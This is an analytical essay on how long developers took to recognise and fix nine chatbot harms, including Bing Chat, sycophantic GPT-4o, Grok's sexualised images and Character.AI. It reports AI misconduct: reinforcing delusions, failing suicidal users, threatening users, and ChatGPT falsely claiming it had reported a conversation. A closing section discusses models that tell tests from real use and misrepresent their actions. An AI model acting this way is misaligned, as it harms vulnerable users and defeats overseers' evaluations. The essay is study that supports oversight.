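| GPT-4o, April version | 24 Apr 2025 | by 27 Apr 2025? | 27 Apr 2025 | 29 Apr 2025 | up to 3 days | up to 3 days | 2 days |
| Bing Chat | 7 Feb 2023 | 23 Nov 2022 | 15 Feb 2023? | 17 Feb 2023 | 76 days before release | 84 days | 2 days |
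| GPT-4o, March version | 27 Mar 2025 | 18 Apr 2025 | 27 Apr 2025 | 7 Aug 2025? | 22 days | 9 days | 102 days |
| Grok, sexualised images | Apr 2025? | 6 May 2025 | 28 Dec 2025? | 14 Jan 2026? | about 1 month | almost 8 months | 17 days |
| ChatGPT, delusions | 30 Nov 2022? | Mar 2025 | 4 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025? | 27–28 months | 4–5 months | 3 days |
| ChatGPT, suicidal users | 30 Nov 2022? | Dec 2024? | 26 Aug 2025 | Sep 2025? | about 2 years | about 8 months | about 1 month |
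| Character.AI | Sep 2022 | Oct 2024? | 29 Oct 2025? | 25 Nov 2025 | 25 months | 12 months | 27 days |

The delusion row starts from ChatGPT's release because GPT-4 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, also reinforced delusions when researchers tested it. The suicide row starts then too, since OpenAI has not said when the weakness in long conversations began. Starting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 would shorten both lags by about 17 months, but they would still be longer than any lag above them in the table.

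The dates of two of the first warnings are also uncertain. The December 2024 date in the suicide row is based on the self-harm flags alleged in the Raine family's complaint. If OpenAI's systems did not raise those flags at the time, the first warning may be the lawsuit itself, which OpenAI responded to the same day. Character.AI's first warning is dated to Megan Garcia's suit, but the company may have known something earlier.

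The dates of remedies are the least certain. In January 2026, X stopped Grok from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such pictures are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). When Reuters reporters ran a second round of 43 test prompts, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

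The table omits Replika and Chai because Replika's limits on erotic roleplay did not address dependence and Chai's 2023 fix seems not to have lasted.

### Time to notice and time to act

In the three slowest cases, most of the delay came before the first known warning. At Character.AI, that warning came 25 months into a 37-month delay, and for delusions reinforced by ChatGPT, it came at least 27 months into a 32-month delay. With Grok's image editing, most of the delay came after the first known warning. Microsoft received its first known warning about Bing Chat before the launch.

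How the delusion lag divides depends on what counts as the first warning. If it were the fourth Vanderbilt case that Bergson and colleagues found, about 17 months of the lag would fall before the warning and 15 months after, though OpenAI could not have seen the hospital's notes.

In at least four of the nine cases, a developer had an early warning and made little use of it:

- **Bing Chat:** Deepa Gupta's complaint was on Microsoft's own forum 76 days before the launch.
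- **GPT-4o, April version:** Expert testers told OpenAI before the release that the model felt slightly off.
- **Grok's images:** 404 Media's report appeared more than seven months before xAI added the "Edit Image" button. A letter followed in 2025 from outside groups, warning that xAI was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Three experts told Reuters that the company had ignored such warnings, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).
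- **Delusions:** Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails of March 2025, but OpenAI made no public admission until August. In the meantime, its support desk sent Allan Brooks mostly generic replies.

The Raine case would be a fifth if the family's account of the flags is right. There is no known warning about Character.AI's own users before Sewell Setzer's death, though the Belgian case had shown the danger at a competitor eleven months earlier.

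Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. A large company receives many complaints, and nobody has counted the ones that sounded just as serious but turned out to be false alarms. A fair test of a support desk would include them.

Developers responded quickly when many people complained at once. The April GPT-4o update annoyed a large number of users in a single weekend, and OpenAI began its rollback on the Monday. By contrast, Gupta was one user, 404 Media was one outlet, and the emails to Altman came from people who were pleased with the product. Once a warning existed, the number of people complaining seems to have mattered more than the quality of the warning, since Gupta's description of Sydney was as accurate as anything the press wrote in February.

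### Testing the explanations

The next table compares each case with four features that might explain a short or long lag.

| Case | Recognition lag | Strangers can see the output | One message shows the harm | The person harmed can tell | The harm resembles a common illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, antisemitic posts | 17 hours | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tay | 1 day | yes | yes | yes | no |
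| GPT-4o, April version | 3 days | no | often | some users | no |
| Bing Chat | 8 or 9 days | no | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4o, March version | 31 days | no | sometimes | some users | no |
| Grok, sexualised images | 8 months | yes | yes | if they find the picture | no |
| ChatGPT, delusions | 32 months | no | rarely | rarely | yes |
| ChatGPT, suicidal users | 33 months | no | sometimes | rarely | yes |
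| Character.AI | 37 months | no | rarely | rarely | yes |

The entries are judgements, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended.

Whether a chatbot's output was public explains less of the difference in lags than Tay and the antisemitic Grok posts suggest. Bing Chat and GPT-4o talked to people in private, but their developers acknowledged the faults within nine days because users published screenshots. Grok's sexualised images were public, and recognition took eight months. Visibility does seem to have influenced which product xAI restricted first. It restricted the public @grok account on 8 January 2026, but a day later the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The comparison is useful because the company and the harm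 were the same in both places.

A screenshot is enough to prove a harm that shows in one message, but even a full transcript may not reveal a harm that builds up gradually. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A user may lose sleep and withdraw from friends without anything unsafe appearing in the text. Morrin and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which chatbots performed worse over several turns than in a single one.

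Harms were usually recognised faster when the harmed person could tell that something was wrong. Users whom Bing threatened knew at once. Brooks complained repeatedly, but only after he had stopped believing what ChatGPT told him. In the three slowest cases, relatives often had to raise the alarm, and many had not seen the conversations until the crisis. The pattern also fits Grok's images, because a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered may never see the result.

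A harm that resembles a common illness is hard to see in statistics. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year for a first episode of psychosis, and chatbots cause two more. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 14 from year to year, so nobody would notice the increase. Two patients with a disease the hospital had never seen would stand out immediately. Microsoft's accounts did not normally post racist abuse, so Tay's first such tweet stood out in the same way.

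The table does not show whether anyone was looking for each harm, because the record mostly describes searches that succeeded or that reporters later asked about. OpenAI, however, responded faster to a fault it monitored for than to one it did not. In June 2025 its automated tools led it to withdraw a faulty version of o4-mini within a week. That spring it was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and it took months to admit that ChatGPT had missed signs of delusion. Monitoring was not the only difference between the two cases, since software can detect forbidden material more easily than a developing delusion.

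### What nine cases can establish

The three slowest harms were all private, gradual, hard for the user to recognise and similar to illnesses people already had. Because these features occur together, nine cases cannot show which matters most. The cases are also not independent. Four of them concern ChatGPT, and the flattery in the two GPT-4o versions probably also contributed to the delusions. Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI model too.

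The cases are also on the list because they became well known. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking developers. The same bias probably affects these nine cases, all of which involve American companies.

A developer that catches a subtle problem early has little reason to announce it. The table may therefore omit gradual, private harms that companies fixed quickly, which would make it exaggerate how long such harms take to recognise. Harms that nobody has found yet would bias it in the opposite direction.

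### Delays in incident databases

Databases of AI incidents contain many more cases. Abraham and colleagues used one, the AI Incident Database, to measure reporting delays. For deepfakes since 2021, the median time from incident to report was one day. A few very late reports raised the mean to 17 days, but about 98% of all reports arrived within four months.

These are delays in reporting by the press and other outsiders, so they correspond to the time until a first warning, not until a developer's acknowledgement. Deepfakes that attract press coverage are also more like Tay's tweets than Character.AI's conversations, because anyone can look at one and see the problem. The figures are therefore weak evidence about slow harms. The researchers also discarded records with a delay of more than five years or a report dated before the incident, which together usually made up 8% to 13% of records.

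Abraham and colleagues used California's collision reports to check how much such a database misses. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because the press was covering the story.

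There is no compulsory record of chatbot harms to compare. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 90% of incidents pass each filter, 53% reach the database, but if half pass each one, fewer than 2% do. A chatbot's shocking public reply passes most of the filters easily, while a slow harm to an isolated person can fail at any of them.

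The same paper reports two American cases for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It also estimates, by extrapolating from OpenAI's figures, that chatbots gave such responses in about 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and most of those conversations presumably did not lead to an injury. Even so, two recorded cases are far too few to show when such a common problem began.

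### The harms still missing from the list

A list of recognised harms leaves out those that nobody has recognised yet, and these tend to have the longest lags. This bias, called truncation, makes the average lag on the list too short.

Suppose developers released 100 products four years ago, each with one hidden harm, and the time to recognise each harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four years. The chance of recognising a harm in the next month is then the same however long it has gone unnoticed. People would have recognised about 63% of the harms (1 − e⁻¹) by now, so a researcher today would miss about 37.

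Those 63 harms have an average lag of about 1.7 years, so the researcher would report less than half the true average of four years. The lags of all 100 harms add up to 400 years. The 37 unrecognised harms have each gone unrecognised for four years and will take another four on average, because the time already passed doesn't affect the time remaining. Their lags total about 294 years (using the unrounded figure of 36.8 harms), which leaves 106 years for the 63 recognised harms.

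Truncation can also create a false trend. If developers had released the products only one year ago, about 22% of the harms would have come to light, with an average lag of just under six months. The researcher might compare the two groups and conclude that recognition had become more than three times as fast, although its speed had not changed.

It is also hard to infer the true average lag from the observed one. If the true mean were 40 years instead of four, the average lag of the harms recognised within four years would rise only from 1.7 to just under 2.0 years. A handful of roughly dated cases could not reveal that difference of about three and a half months. But with a true mean of 40 years, more than 90% of the harms would still be unknown after four years.

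Published figures can also make recent lags look shorter than they are, because they leave out harms that have not yet been found. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfakes from before 2019 often came to light years later, whereas those since 2021 usually took a day. Reporting probably did get faster, but their data end in September 2025, so they could not include a 2023 deepfake that took five years to come to light. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner the first report of an adverse reaction appeared. They attribute this largely to better monitoring. But their list contains only drugs withdrawn by 2013, so it includes a drug launched in 2005 only if it was reported and withdrawn within eight years.

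Researchers can correct for part of this. Abraham and colleagues used past reporting delays to estimate how many recent deepfake incidents had not yet been reported, and multiplied the count for the latest month by up to five. This correction works reasonably well when nearly all reports arrive within four months. It would not work for a harm like delusion reinforcement, because those delays are known only for cases that somebody eventually noticed.

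The effect is already substantial for chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a harm new to that model that takes two years to recognise cannot appear on any list before August 2027.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug researchers can reduce this bias by starting with every approved drug, including those with no known problem. Downing, Shah and colleagues did this in a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA (abstract reprinted by katheride in *Hot Topics*, on a college library's website). They took all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. For each drug, they looked for the FDA's first response to a newly identified risk, which could be a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a public safety communication.

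The FDA had taken such action on 71 of the medicines (32%). Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, with the middle half of cases between 2.5 and 6.0 years. Every medicine had more than six years of follow-up, so the study could detect many slow problems, but it could miss a harm that took 15 years to emerge.

Psychiatric medicines had 3.8 times the rate of safety actions, after the researchers allowed for other differences. The abstract does not explain why. Perhaps trials before approval detect fewer of the harms in people who are already mentally ill, which would be relevant to chatbots.

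The median also depends on what counts as an action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster procedure between 2011 and 2020. It also counted smaller additions to the label's warnings, and found a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Cancer drugs differ from other medicines, and these were newer, so counting smaller changes may explain only part of the difference.

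The slowest chatbot harms took 32 to 37 months to recognise, which does not look unusually long against the median of 4.2 years for FDA action on drugs, but this does not show that chatbot developers are quicker than drug regulators. Clinical trials expose many of a drug's harms before the FDA acts, whereas no chatbot in the table went through comparable trials. A regulator's action is also a more demanding endpoint than a company's admission in a blog post. And a drug's formula normally stays the same, so evidence about it accumulates, while a chatbot's developer may replace the model several times a year.

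Chatbots also spread much faster than most new medicines. A harm that affects one in 100,000 people could have produced a thousand cases almost at once among ChatGPT's first 100 million users. On that basis, ChatGPT's harms should have come to light sooner than a drug's. Also, ChatGPT had been available for only four years on 30 November 2026, so no lag counted from its release could yet be as long as the median for medicines.

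## What the lags imply for releasing and learning

Defenders of iterative deployment argue that developers learn things from public use that they cannot learn in a laboratory, and should learn them while AI systems are still fairly weak. For this to make later systems safer, four premises have to hold:

1. Harms show when people use the system.
2. They show before they have done much damage.
3. The developer can trace them to a cause.
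4. The developer acts on what it finds.

All four more or less held for Tay and for Grok's antisemitic posts. The slower cases give reason to doubt each of them.

### What use revealed that tests had missed

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best evidence for releasing and learning. OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test looked good, and the company launched the update although some expert testers felt that something was off. Users noticed the model's flattery within a weekend. OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

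The case for keeping GPT-4o in the laboratory longer depends on what testers would have done with the extra time. Another year of single prompts would not have exposed a weakness that appears after hundreds of messages. But testers could have held longer conversations, posing as the vulnerable users Krueger and Østergaard had worried about.

OpenAI also based the repairs in its October 2025 update partly on real conversations. It estimated that, in live traffic, replies that fell short of its rules became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. These are the company's own estimates, but *DelusionEval* also found GPT-5.4 much safer than GPT-4o.

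JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT studied often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, but the margins of error overlapped. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers wrote in March 2026 that clinicians would consider every version's rate of such answers unacceptable.

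A release can also be very small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

The slow harms did show in use. The people who saw them were nurses, parents and support agents, who could not change the model.

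### How large a trial would have to be

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, the chance that a trial of *n* users contains no case is 0.9999ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one case requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 users. The trial must also follow them for as long as the harm takes to develop. If that is three months, a two-week trial of a million new users would probably miss it.

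Studies of chatbots have been far smaller. OpenAI's trial with MIT had 981 participants, so it had about a 9% chance of including at least one such case if the harm developed within 28 days. Guingrich and Graziano describe earlier studies that followed 118 people through seven five-minute chats over three weeks, and 28 new Replika users over 12 weeks.

A single case is enough to reveal a harm only if somebody recognises it. Suppose three people in 10,000 would develop an illness in a year anyway, and a chatbot raises that to four. Among 30,000 users, researchers would expect 12 cases instead of nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, they would need two groups of about 550,000 people each: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0003 + 0.0004) / 0.0001².

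University researchers could hardly recruit 1.1 million people for a year, but that is only about one in 700 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Some harms are so rare, or so similar to ordinary illness, that only a developer with a released product can measure them. This supports learning from use, but only if the developer sets up the groups and keeps them going.

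### Who bears the cost

About three people in the 30,000-user trial would suffer the harm. If the developer released the same version to 400 million people, roughly the number of people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2025, about 40,000 would suffer it over the same period. OpenAI says it widens access gradually, but the April update went from a small A/B test to everyone within two days.

OpenAI could fairly reply that delaying a release also harms people. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, and a year-long trial would have left most people with the older model for another year. Slow trials make more sense for changes that add a risk, such as a warmer manner or a longer memory, than for safety fixes.

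The best-known objection comes from Adam Raine's father, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) recalled that on the day Adam died, Altman had said in a public talk that companies should release AI systems and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?"

Altman was comparing today's chatbots with the more powerful systems he expects, and the stakes for society may well be lower now. Raine was talking about one family, for whom the stakes could not have been higher. Both can be right. Their disagreement is about whether a benefit to future users justifies a risk to current users who have not agreed to it. People who join a drug trial are told the risks first, but the Raines had thought ChatGPT was a study tool.

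Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that regulators failed to act on social media before harms became widespread and should not repeat the mistake with chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites the claims against Character.AI and calls for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments.

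Their case is stronger for companion apps than for the April update to GPT-4o. Nearly everyone who received the flattering update was annoyed at worst, and OpenAI withdrew it in days. Character.AI's teenage users had no such protection for three years. A short lag can still allow widespread harm, since Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after X and xAI say they became aware of the problem.

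### Tracing a harm through several updates

OpenAI traced the April flattery to its reward signals within about a week. Its engineers could compare the model with the previous version, and they knew which changes they had just made. A harm that develops slowly is much harder to trace because the model keeps changing in the meantime.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between 13 May 2024 and 25 April 2025, about one every 2.3 months. At that pace, it would have released six or seven in the 15 months between GPT-4o's release and the company's August 2025 admissions. Each update could combine several changes, so an engineer looking back might have to consider dozens of possible causes. A user who became ill after a year of use would have talked to about five versions.

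Outsiders have the same difficulty. Allan Brooks's conversation took place in May 2025, and Steven Adler published his analysis of it that October. When Nolan asked OpenAI about the findings, a spokesperson replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses. That was true, but a company that updates its model every few months can say the same about almost any careful study.

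The dates when harms began help only a little in identifying their cause. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Only 86 gave a month for the start of the harm, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. The paper notes that OpenAI released a sycophantic update and a new memory feature that worked across chats that April, but that the cluster may merely reflect growing use. The form used to collect the accounts opened only in August, so people may also have been more likely to report recent harms.

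A developer can improve its model without proving that chatbot use made anyone ill. It can replay old conversations, as *DelusionEval* did, see which versions endorse delusions, and retrain them. Doctors may never be able to say what made a particular patient ill, and Østergaard told Neuroscience News that a causal link between chatbot use and psychological harm is "difficult to prove". The premise that developers can trace harms to a cause is therefore more plausible for a chatbot's behaviour than for a user's illness.

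### Whether the developer acts

Developers acted fastest when they had little to give up. xAI deleted a few lines of instructions that nobody wanted, and OpenAI restored a version that it preferred anyway. Acting on the slower harms meant giving up something that users liked, such as long conversations with GPT-4o or teenagers' open-ended chats with Character.AI's characters. OpenAI's researchers proposed break reminders after the MIT study, but the company took months to add them.

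This is the weakest premise, because a developer can satisfy the other three and still do nothing. It is also the one outsiders can influence most. Lawsuits, press reports and regulators give developers more reason to act sooner, and OpenAI made its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued.

### Slow growth and not looking

Some delay is unavoidable. If dependence on a companion chatbot takes a year to build up, nobody can observe it in the first month. The rest comes from people not looking for a harm that has already happened, or not passing on what they saw.

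The time delusions take to develop explains little of the delay in recognising them. Brooks's crisis lasted about three weeks, and other patients became ill within days, yet OpenAI took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to admit the problem. Even if a typical case took a year to develop, 20 months would remain unexplained. Part of that gap may exist because earlier models had weaker effects and so produced fewer cases to notice.

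Only 64 of the 185 Human Line Project reports gave a length of chatbot use. Among those, the median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from five to 24 months. The researchers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, but length of use is a poor guide to how long the harm took to develop. Brooks, for example, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years before his conversation about pi.

Slow growth matters more for companion chatbots. Even if it had begun the day Character.AI opened, a year-long follow-up like Zhang and colleagues' would have taken up about a third of the company's 37-month lag.

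| Remedy | Delay it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running comparison groups | Slow growth | Published randomised trials lasted three to four weeks, and a one-year study had no random assignment |
| Searches of the company's own logs | Not looking | In use at OpenAI, on its own terms |
| Channels for families and clinicians | Not looking, or not passing reports on | A support group's web form and alerts for parents exist, but a clinical reporting system is only a proposal |
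| Required incident reports | Waiting after a warning | The law covers some systems and some kinds of report |

### Comparison groups that last a year

A/B tests already divide users at random, but they end when the company decides whether to launch. A developer could keep some users on a different setting for a year, such as memory turned off or a less affectionate manner, and compare the groups every month. This would give the developer a chance to detect a harm as soon as enough cases existed, though the harm would take just as long to develop.

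The developer would see how people use the chatbot but not whether they are well. Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated transcripts to health records, which would add that information and, they think, move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". They also suggest recruiting the same patients for supervised experiments that compare chatbots with different levels of sycophancy.

People also drop out of long studies. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants did not return for the second survey, and 108 of those who returned had stopped using Character.AI. Researchers especially need to hear from people who stopped because the chatbot was making their lives worse. A company could measure who stopped using its product, but it would still have to ask them why.

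### Searching the logs

Searching logs is the easiest way to reduce the delay caused by not looking for harms, because the developer already has the conversations. By November 2025 OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use logged conversations to predict a new model's faults before release. Engineers take recent conversations, strip out details that identify the user, and replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model. They then search the new replies for faults and estimate how common each will be. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release. Across the releases it studied,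 the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of ten in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about seven.

The method would probably have caught the April flattery, since that showed in single replies. Delusions are harder to catch. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than one message in 200,000. It has estimated that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered 95% of those messages well, the bad replies would make up one message in 200,000, which is at the limit. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it would not show what the user would have written back or how the exchange would have gone after another hundred messages.

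The simulation works only because people have used an earlier model, which is a point in favour of iterative deployment. But a developer has no conversations to replay before the first people use a new kind of product, as teenagers did with Character.AI in 2022.

Outsiders cannot easily check such searches. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI's October 2025 estimates because the company neither described its method in detail nor committed to updating the figures regularly. Belli recalls that social media companies once gave outside researchers access to internal data, but could withdraw it at any time where no law required it, as in the United States. However, OpenAI found that auditors can run a less accurate version of its simulation with public data. Predictions from 100,000 conversations in the public WildChat collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for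 predictions from recent private conversations.

### Channels for families and clinicians

Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support desk were clear. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), he responded to the first generic reply by writing that this was a report of psychological harm and asking for the safety or legal team. The next reply encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

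Adler sympathises with support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often aren't trained to help someone in crisis. But if a support agent could have run the classifiers that Adler later ran on Brooks's chats, the complaint would have been much harder to mistake for a question about settings.

Relatives can report harms that users don't recognise in themselves. In the Human Line Project accounts, loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised their beliefs as a sign of illness, was 38 percentage points more common when someone other than the user wrote the report. Relatives may also be more likely to write about severe cases, and four of their accounts described deaths by suicide. None of the 185 accounts has been verified, and the researchers treat them as an early signal, not a measure of how common the harm is.

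Raine testified that OpenAI had told neither parents nor regulators about conversations like Adam's, and that the family "only found out by chance", about a week after his death. Raine (2025) wrote to senators in *Questions for the Record* that safety and mental health, rather than profit or engagement, should guide the standards for intervening in teenagers' chats. The alerts OpenAI has offered parents since September 2025 help individual children, but they add to general knowledge only if the company counts them and publishes the count.

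Clinicians have no equivalent route, but the system Morrin and colleagues propose would give them one. The study of patients' chat logs that UCSF planned with Stanford could show what to collect.

### Required reports

An incident-reporting law can shorten the time between a warning and a public response, but not the time before the warning, because a company cannot report a harm it has not noticed. Under a 15-day deadline in 2025, the delighted emails that Altman received in March would probably not have triggered a report, since they described no injury. Brooks's complaint explicitly described one, and if he sent it in June, the authorities would have known weeks before OpenAI's admission.

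Existing laws cover only part of this. The European Union's AI Act has a reporting duty for high-risk systems that leaves out most ordinary chatbots, but a separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually to the state from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count gives little information about conversations in which the chatbot failed to refer a user.

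Reports also capture only what the definition of an incident covers. Deaths and hospital admissions are easy to define, but a teenager who gradually stops seeing her friends would not qualify under most definitions, so detecting the slowest harms would still require comparison groups.

### Faults that hide

The quick cases were quick because someone disliked what the chatbot wrote. They are much weaker evidence about faults that no user would notice, such as a model behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. There is some reason to take that possibility seriously. In OpenAI's simulation study, GPT-5.2 classified some traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each, though the study does not show that GPT-5.2 did.

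The same study reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which an ordinary user would hardly notice. OpenAI says its automated search of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before release. Finding some other faults depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that this may stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

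*AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, notes that ChatGPT could describe why encouraging a delusion is wrong and still do it. It concludes that the model's knowledge of right and wrong was not straightforwardly connected to its behaviour. Reward signals that favour agreement could produce this mismatch without any hidden aim, and OpenAI has traced at least the April flattery to such signals. The mismatch does show that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to predict how it will treat users.

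No model in the nine cases is known to have hidden a fault from its developer. The closest case was ChatGPT falsely telling Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI.
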